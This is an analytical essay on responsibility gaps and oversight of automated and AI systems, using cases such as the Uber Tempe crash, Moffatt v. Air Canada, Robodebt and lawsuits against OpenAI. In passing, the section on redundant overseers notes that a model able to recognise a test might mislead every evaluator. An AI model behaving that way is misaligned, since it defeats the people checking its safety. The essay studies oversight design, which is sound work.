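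With many hands, several people may each be partly at fault, whereas a responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines create such gaps. We normally blame people only for things they could foresee and control. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict how it will behave after it has learned from new data, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame either.

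Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that people create or prevent gaps in responsibility through their choices about who answers for a machine. This seems right in most cases. A company that cannot predict a particular mistake can usually predict that its system will make some. It can decide in advance who will watch for them, who can stop the system and who will compensate the people affected. If a hiring model turns out to be biased, the testers might say that they didn't build it, and the developers might say that nobody asked them to test for bias. Both may be right about what they were told to do, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote the instructions.

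Johnson's reply leaves some gaps. A careful company might assign all these duties and still cause a harm that no one could have anticipated. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame, although someone may still have a duty to pay for the harm.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argued that when responsibility for a failure is unclear, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the automated system. In her analogy, the operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. A few case studies can show how this happens, but they can't establish how common it is.

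### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup operator, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of transport accidents in the United States but does not decide who is legally liable. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the failure of the vehicle's operator, Vasquez, to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also lists contributing failures at Uber, which assessed safety risks poorly, supervised operators ineffectively, and did too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention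 to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, the pedestrian, crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee automated-vehicle testing well enough.

According to the NTSB's full report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted an imminent collision, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard in such an emergency and to rely on the operator instead.

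The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its automatic brakes on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

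Uber had also made the operator's job harder. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Managers rarely checked the videos from inside the cars, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos before the crash. On her last trip, she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

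The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. The prosecutor there, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. The case went back to the first office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023), and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

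LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that lawyers for the driver, Vasquez, said she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone while a television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

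The case fits Elish's pattern only in part. Vasquez had more control than many operators have, since she could have looked up at any time, and the NTSB found that nothing blocked her view of Herzberg. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for not looking. But managers removed the second operator, left the emergency brakes off and seldom checked the videos. Those choices affected every car in the fleet, and prosecutors charged none of the managers. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

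Uber did more to put things right than the criminal case required. It settled privately with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and kept Volvo's automatic braking system on. It had changed its own radar frequencies to avoid the interference, a fix that was evidently possible before the crash.

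### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In a much smaller Canadian case, Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot and failed. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could buy a normal ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. A page the chatbot linked to gave the correct rule, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

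In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, without a lawyer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The adjudicator called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

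California has since adopted a similar principle in law. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself in the state's civil courts by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether its product caused the harm, or argue that someone else was at fault.

Moffatt's case was unusually simple. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an Air Canada employee had already admitted it was misleading, and the loss was easy to calculate. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the ruling doesn't show whether well-drafted terms could have protected the airline.

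### Why supply chains make it harder

The tribunal did not need to find out who built Air Canada's chatbot, because the airline was responsible for its website either way. In many other disputes it does matter who built the system, and the answer can involve several companies. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "algorithmic supply chain" for a group of organisations that each contribute to producing, deploying or using an AI system, with data flowing between them.

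One of their examples is companies that repackage Amazon's facial recognition as exam-monitoring software and sell it to universities. Suppose the facial recognition works less well on some students' faces, and the software wrongly reports one of those students for cheating. The university sees only the report. The software company sees what Amazon's service returned but doesn't know how Amazon trained it. Amazon may not know that anyone is using the service for exams. The same fault could affect every other product built on the service, and none of the companies that make those products could repair it.

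Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see, which is often only one or two steps away. This is a serious problem for laws that rely on risk assessments, because assessing a risk properly requires knowing both how a system was built, which developers usually know, and how people use it, which deployers usually know.

The chain can also change from one use to the next. For example, a camera system might send an image to a second company's face identification service only when it detects a face, and the result might trigger an alert from a third company. The full list of participants may not exist until the system has produced its output. An investigator who arrives months later will need records made at the time.

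Companies also use contracts to shift risk to their customers. A small business that wants a large provider's AI service generally has to accept standard terms that let the provider change or withdraw the service and disclaim liability for the results of its use. European data protection law puts the main duties on the "controller", who decides how and why to process personal data, and fewer on a "processor", who follows the controller's instructions. Providers usually describe themselves as processors, even when they use customers' data to improve their own products. The EU's top court has held that what a company does with the data counts for more than what the contract calls it, but this makes a difference only if someone sues or a regulator investigates.

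Cobbe and colleagues warn that holding the wrong party accountable can shield the one in control. This is a possible objection to always holding the deployer responsible, as in Moffatt's case. The injured person can find a defendant, but the developer has little reason to improve its product if its contract prevents the deployer from recovering the damages from it. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI providers could check who their customers are and what they plan to do, as banks do. They admit that a provider would still see only one or two more steps of the chain, and they don't offer a full solution.

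### When every part passes its own check

A single organisation can create a similar problem by connecting many AI agents. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, shows that each agent can obey its limits while the bank's decisions as a whole discriminate.

The proof uses two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has little credit history ("thin files"), so the bank is less certain about those applicants. Each agent estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. A local check tests whether any two applicants with the same adjusted score get the same decision. Every agent always passes this check, yet the thin-file group gets fewer loans because the penalty lowers its members' scores more.

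Suppose applicants with long histories and applicants with thin files both have scores that average 650 points and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. The agents subtract 10 points from the first group and 40 from the second, and they approve anyone who still has at least 620. They would approve about 66 percent of the first group and 42 percent of the second. The second rate is 0.64 of the first, well short of the four-fifths rule used for hiring.

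The proof is weaker evidence about agents working together than it may appear, because a single agent would produce the same gap. The mistake is a check that never compares the groups. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the result deliberately modest and list failures that do require several agents, such as permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For instance, if one agent is allowed to read customers' records and another is allowed to send emails outside the bank, the two could leak data that neither could leak alone.

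The paper includes simulations but no evidence from a working bank, and it presents its proposed controls as a research agenda. Its practical advice is still sensible: fair-lending law can judge a bank by the overall pattern of its loans, so the bank needs someone whose job is to watch that pattern. Checking everything in advance won't be enough, because determining whether a system of collective decisions has any responsibility gaps is, in general, too hard to compute for large systems, according to a proof cited by De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues.

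### Measuring how much each party contributed

The usual legal test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. It gives strange results when there are several causes. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single voter made the difference, so by this test nobody caused the victory.

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that avoids this:

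*degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)*

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's own act became decisive. If no such changes could make the act decisive in the right way, the degree is 0.

In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5. After that, one more switch would change the winner. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, any one of the six who voted for the winner could change the result by switching, so *k* is 0 and each of them has a degree of 1.

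Suppose a developer's code misreads a claimant's disability record, and the benefits office that deployed the software has set the income limit too low. Either mistake alone would have ended her payments, and both take effect in the same overnight run. Under the usual test, neither organisation is responsible, because the other's mistake would have ended the payments anyway. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the developer's mistake becomes decisive once one thing is changed, by removing the office's mistake. So *k* is 1 and the developer's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same reasoning gives the office 1/2.

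Those two halves add up to one, but only by coincidence.

| Case | *k* | Degree for each contributor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Two faults, each sufficient | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two faults, both necessary | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three checkers who all miss a mistake | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The last row assumes that any of the three checkers could have stopped the mistake alone. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, even though two others were also checking. Adding people to a task dilutes responsibility on this measure only if the harm would still have happened if any one of them had acted differently.

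Timing also affects the degree of responsibility. If the developer's mistake ended the payments in March and the office's would have ended them in April, the office did not cause the March loss, and its degree is 0. The developer's degree could be 1/2 or 1, depending on which alternative situations the analyst treats as realistic. Chockler and Halpern get both answers for a similar example, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. A company's lawyers could therefore dispute how the events are modeled as well as what happened.

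The measure does not account for fault. Suppose the software that ended the claimant's payments ran on a cloud provider's servers and could not have run that night without them. The provider's degree of responsibility would then be 1, twice that of either organisation that made a mistake, even though the provider did nothing wrong. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that considers what is normal, which could help here because misreading records is a departure from normal, unlike keeping servers running.

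Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it knew before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10.

If a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its code contains a decisive fault, and a 20 percent chance that it contains a fault that would share responsibility equally with somebody else's, its blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.2. If a standard test that it skipped would have revealed a decisive fault with certainty, its blame based on what it should have known would be 1. Lawyers often argue about this difference between what a party believed and what it should have known. The definition leaves out the party's intentions and the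 alternatives it had, which Chockler and Halpern accept are necessary for moral judgement.

In the Tempe crash, several contributions were probably decisive or close to it. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision, and Volvo's brakes would have avoided it in most simulations. The measure helps show that Vasquez's responsibility did not reduce Uber's, but it can't be used to decide whom to prosecute.

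### Four legal solutions

Lawmakers have several ways to make sure that somebody answers for a harm without first settling exactly how much each party contributed.

| Approach | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Makes a company pay without proof that it was careless | Careful and careless companies both pay |
| Joint liability | Lets the injured person recover everything from any liable party | The richest party may pay for others' mistakes |
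| Duties fixed by role | Tells each party its job in advance | The role may not match who has control |
| Named manager | Makes one person answer for an activity | The manager may lack the power to prevent the harm |

Strict liability addresses the responsibility gap because a court doesn't need to find anyone who deserves blame. The EU's lawmakers see it as the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technology fairly, according to the recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A company that must pay for accidents even when it isn't at fault has a reason to look for precautions that a court would never have thought to demand. But it may also withdraw a useful product that it can't insure at a reasonable price.

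Joint liability protects the injured person if one of the companies cannot pay. Suppose a developer and a deployer are both liable for €90,000 of damage and the developer goes bankrupt. If each owed only half, the injured person would lose €45,000. Under joint liability, she can recover the full €90,000 from the deployer, which must then try to recover some of it from the developer. The loss falls on a company that helped to cause the harm and could have chosen a sounder supplier.

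Assigning duties by role works best when the law describes the roles accurately. The EU AI Act gives one set of duties to developers and another to deployers. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues criticised the proposed version because a deployer that used an AI service for a new purpose could become responsible for how someone else had trained it. The deployer could not meet those requirements, and the company that could meet them would not have to. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give information to the companies that build on them, but this doesn't give those companies control over the model.

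Britain has applied the named-manager approach to banks since 2016. Each bank must tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each important area, and regulators can fine a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a failure there. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which a sister company had built with many subcontractors. Many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and the next year they fined its former chief information officer about £81,600 for not making sure that the bank supervised its supplier properly.

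Many people were involved in the failure at TSB. The regulators asked whether the person responsible for overseeing the supplier had done his job, so they did not have to find the programmer who made the mistake. AI companies could do something similar by naming an owner for each important decision, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. But a company might name someone too junior to refuse a release date, which would create another crumple zone. A fair rule would punish managers only for failing to use powers they actually had.

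### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines strict and joint liability and applies them to software. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law.

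A person claiming compensation must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

The directive makes the manufacturer liable, along with the maker of a defective component if the main manufacturer agreed to include it. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service also counts as a manufacturer. A company that retrains a model for a new purpose might therefore be liable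 as a manufacturer.

Several rules deal with the difficulties that Cobbe and colleagues describe. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. A company can't reduce what it owes her because a third party also contributed, and it can't exclude its liability to her by contract. Companies can still share the cost among themselves. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to claim money back from a small business that supplied it with faulty software.

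The biggest change may be to the rules on evidence. If a claimant shows that her case is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely, the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. Without them, a person harmed by a model that even its developers don't fully understand might never prove her case.

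Under the directive, people can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or a wrongly refused loan or benefit, and it would not have covered Moffatt's lost refund. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault-based claims about AI but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims depend on each country's ordinary law.

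One defence partly brings back Matthias's gap. A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. A developer could argue this about a model's unexpected behaviour. The test is based on all available knowledge, not just the company's own, so the defence won't help a company that simply failed to look. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances, and the manufacturer then pays even for harms that no one could have anticipated.

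Free open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. Claims also expire, normally ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Developers usually release a new model well before then, and they may not keep the old model or the records needed to examine it.

### Private suits against OpenAI

American courts have begun to consider similar questions in cases about chatbots. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints in the same October week that eight states sued OpenAI. The company now faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

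The legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three of the new cases in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of negligence. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old. In an earlier case, described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by a couple whose daughter had epilepsy and died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

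These are allegations, and no court appears to have decided after a trial whether OpenAI is liable for a user's death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in November the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

The supply chain is shorter here than in the benefits cases because OpenAI both builds ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so it can't blame a separate deployer. The main dispute is more likely to be about the user's role. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. The company replied that ChatGPT had not caused his death, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms by getting around its safety measures. His parents argue that the product should have protected a vulnerable teenager. His earlier difficulties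 and the chatbot's answers could both have contributed, so proving one cause would not rule out the other.

Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, since strict liability in the United States generally covers products and not services or ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product claims over her son's death proceed as far as they concerned the app's design. The judge also let her pursue Google as an alleged component maker because of its part in building the underlying technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a final ruling on either point.

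If a case like Raine's reaches a jury, California's rules for dividing damages could greatly affect how much each defendant pays. In most negligence cases, any liable defendant may have to pay all of the family's economic losses, such as funeral costs. For noneconomic losses, such as the loss of love and companionship, each defendant pays only a share equal to its percentage of fault. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, the jury's percentages must add up to 100, so any share assigned to someone outside the case reduces what the family can recover from OpenAI.

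## When several overseers work better than one, and when they work worse

Extra overseers can catch what one of them misses, but they can also get in each other's way or wait for each other to act. In Australia, a scheme known as Robodebt wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money. It ran for about four years, even though lawyers, journalists, an ombudsman and a tribunal all had reason to doubt that it was legal.

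### Why more overseers can help

Two overseers may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. New York's Comptroller, for example, found many potential violations of the hiring law that the city's consumer department had overlooked at the same companies. Without the Comptroller's review, few people would have known how much the department was missing.

Several overseers are also harder to capture than one. An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee, perhaps because its staff hope to work there. A company that has captured one regulator still faces attorneys general, journalists and private lawsuits. This protection is weaker when the overseers all recruit from the same small group of people, as AI evaluators do.

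Small, local overseers may know more about the people they serve. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied this in American policing, where reformers wanted to merge small departments into large ones that they expected to be more efficient. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared departments serving similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and elsewhere. They found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed the smaller ones across their measures.

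By contrast, they found that metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few organisations provided radio communications and crime laboratories, which the public rarely deals with directly. AI oversight might work similarly, with a health regulator judging how doctors use a model and a shared laboratory testing the model itself.

The comparison with policing has limits. Part of Ostrom's explanation was that dissatisfied residents could move to a better-run town, but a benefits claimant can't choose another benefits office. Residents can also judge their local police more easily than they can judge a language model. And separate authorities won't necessarily work together. Researchers who developed the idea of polycentric governance in 1961, including Ostrom's husband Vincent, thought that whether they did had to be checked in each case.

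Separate overseers can also try different rules. New York and California, for example, have set different deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. After a few years, researchers could compare the two states to see which received more useful reports, which would not be possible under a single national rule.

### How extra overseers can make things worse

Dividing oversight among several bodies can leave gaps. OpenAI's four embedded assessors each have their own scope, and a problem outside all four scopes may get no attention. Overseers can also duplicate each other's work. A developer may have to answer similar questions from the European Commission, the FTC and several states, and the engineers who help write those answers have less time to fix the product.

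Companies may also choose the overseer they prefer, which lawyers call forum shopping. In March 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its type of banking licence, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator with a reputation for leniency. Fees from the firms it supervised funded the office, so it had a reason to attract them. Countrywide was close to collapse within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. An AI company can't easily choose its regulator if the rules depend on where its users live, but it can often choose which evaluators to invite.

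If every overseer has a veto, adding more overseers will also block more safe products. For example, if three overseers each mistakenly veto 10 percent of safe products, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block about 27 percent of them.

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that this could make the facilities less secure. Each new guard is another insider who might steal. Guards may become lazy because they expect their colleagues to be alert. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

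All of these problems could arise with AI. Suppose 50 outside evaluators can see an AI company's secrets, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of leaking something serious. The chance of at least one serious leak in a year would be about 5 percent. A developer might also release a model sooner because several organisations had examined it, even if none of them had examined its most dangerous ability.

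Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards, unlike spare parts in a machine, affect each other's performance. He thought the same problem arose in deciding how many people to assign to any safety task. But he added that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible, so that nobody is ever alone with dangerous material. An AI company could similarly require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights.

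### How much an extra check is worth

Suppose three overseers each have a 0.6 chance of catching a serious fault. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, so together they would catch about 94 percent of serious faults.

That result depends heavily on the word "independently". Suppose there is also a 0.3 chance that the company's evidence is misleading, and that all three overseers rely on it and miss the fault. The chance that nobody catches it is then:

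*0.3 + 0.7 × 0.064 = 0.345*

The chance of failure is now more than five times as high. The table shows what happens with other numbers of overseers.

| Overseers | Chance that all miss the fault, if independent | Chance that all miss it, with a 0.3 chance of misleading shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.307 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.300 |

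Adding overseers who read the same files cannot bring the figure in the last column below 0.3. Letting one of the original three gather its own evidence helps much more. If that overseer keeps its 0.6 chance of catching the fault even when the company's files are misleading, the chance that all three miss it falls to about 0.165, whereas adding seven more overseers who read the files would reduce it only to 0.300.

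These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But outside evaluators of AI companies share a lot of evidence, often test results and documents that the company provides, and a model that can recognise a test might mislead all of them. Five reassuring reports on the same model may therefore be only slightly better evidence than one.

### Waiting for somebody else to act

An overseer who notices a fault still has to act, which can take time or money, or damage a good relationship with the company. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analysed a game in which everyone benefits if one person acts, but each would rather leave the job to someone else.

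Suppose *n* overseers learn of the same fault. Each gets a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts, and nothing if nobody does. Anyone who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A single overseer would act, because *b* − *c* is better than nothing. With two or more, each has a reason to wait, because it gets *b* without losing *c* if another acts.

In the game's symmetric mixed equilibrium, every overseer acts with the same probability, and none can do better by changing it. Acting gives *b* − *c* for certain. Waiting gives *b* unless all the others wait too. If *q* is the probability that any one overseer waits, the two choices are equally good when:

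*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*<sup>n−1</sup>)

This means that *q*<sup>n−1</sup> equals *c*/*b*. The chance that all *n* overseers wait is then:

*q*<sup>n</sup> = (*c*/*b*)<sup>n/(n−1)</sup>

The table gives the results when acting costs a fifth of the benefit to each overseer, so that *c*/*b* is 0.2.

| Overseers | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
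| 3 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Adding overseers makes things worse here because each new one gives the others another reason to wait. The overseers don't benefit from the extra waiting, since each still gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as if it were certain to act.

The model makes strong assumptions. As Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke describe it, one volunteer is enough, and the players all learn of the task at the same time, have the same amount to gain and lose, and cannot agree on who should act. Real overseers can talk to each other, and they have different things to gain and lose. An evaluator who criticises a company may lose access to it, while a journalist who does so may get a front-page story. One volunteer may not be enough either, since an evaluator can warn about an AI model but can't withdraw it.

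The model fails more directly when an overseer has a legal duty to act. If a regulator must investigate and would lose more by ignoring that duty than by carrying it out, it will investigate regardless of what the other overseers do. The others can then safely wait, but their waiting becomes dangerous if the regulator neglects its duty and nobody enforces it.

The evidence for the prediction is also mixed. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* argues that experiments don't support the claim that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer, and offers a different model that fits some of the data better. *Let George Do It* notes that many large groups have overcome this kind of free riding. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why overseers might wait than for predicting how often they will.

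One remedy is to ask each overseer by name. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, in which every station has to answer in turn and a single "no-go" stops the countdown, so nobody can stay silent in the hope that someone else will object. An AI company could similarly require each of its safety teams to record a yes or a no before it releases a model.

### Why Robodebt's overseers did not stop it

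Robodebt used simple automation and no machine learning. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the earnings people declared with the figures their employers had reported to the tax office. If a person did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given.

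Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. If her employer had reported the money as a full year's income, the system would calculate her earnings as A$1,000 every fortnight. It would then bill her to recover some of her benefits.

According to the royal commission into Robodebt, whose overview is reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff had previously checked about 20,000 suspicious files a year by hand. The new system was supposed to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It was the largest part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

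In late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the royal commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice on to Human Services at the time. But Human Services evidently learned of the concern, because in February 2015 it told two ministers in writing that the scheme would need new legislation.

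The proposal sent to a Cabinet committee in March said that the scheme needed no legislation, and did not mention averaging. The ministers could have stopped the scheme, but the committee did not get the legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, intentionally misled Social Services officials about whether the scheme would use averaging.

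The social services minister, Scott Morrison, had signed the February document that mentioned new legislation. The royal commission referred him for investigation, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that he had relied on the official briefings for the March meeting. His proposal was one of 51 in that year's social services budget, and ministers had little time to check each one. The ministers were in the same position as the three overseers who read the same misleading files.

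The online system went into full operation in September 2016. By the end of the year, the press was reporting many complaints about wrong debts. Critics rightly asked whether averaging was legal, but they could not see the 2014 advice or make anyone answer. Officials had also made complaining harder by deliberately leaving the compliance team's telephone number off the letters. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix practical problems. The Goulburn Post reports that the royal commission accused the minister Alan Tudge of using the media to discourage criticism and inhibit scrutiny.

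The complaints did reach the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who opened an investigation that January. He could have compelled the departments to hand over documents but only asked for them, according to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*. Both departments withheld important documents. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office.

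The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, still doubted that the scheme was lawful. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that his draft raised questions about legality but the final version left them out. He later said he should have referred the matter to a tribunal.

His report, published in April 2017, probably helped the scheme survive. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the royal commission concluded the investigation "did more harm than good", because supporters of the scheme could use it to deflect criticism. Human Services resumed the scheme, which continued for another two and a half years. Sagan had warned that an extra check can make people feel safer than they are.

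Meanwhile, in March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that the government could not legally enforce a debt based on averaging. But he could decide only the case in front of him. First-level benefits rulings stayed unpublished unless someone appealed, and Human Services did not appeal this ruling or similar ones that followed. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on averaging.

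Even Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). In August 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the firm finalise it.

The matter finally progressed when it reached the Federal Court, which could make a public, binding order. In early 2019, Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, backed a claim by Madeleine Masterton. The department then recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato, who also wanted interest on money the government had taken from her tax refund.

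In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government announced it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. On 27 November, five years after the first legal warning, it agreed to court orders declaring that such information could not establish Amato's debt.

The royal commission began only in August 2022, after a change of government. It obtained more than 958,000 documents, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. The Australian Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

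The commission was far too late to stop the scheme, but its evidence led to more compensation. A 2021 settlement of A$112 million had not taken that evidence into account. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.7 billion the government had hoped to save.

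Officials have faced fewer consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it. It reconsidered after a separate inspector criticised how it made that decision, and in March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had acted corruptly. Both had already retired. The anti-corruption commission did not refer them to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use the key admissions they had made to its investigators.

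### What a working handoff needs

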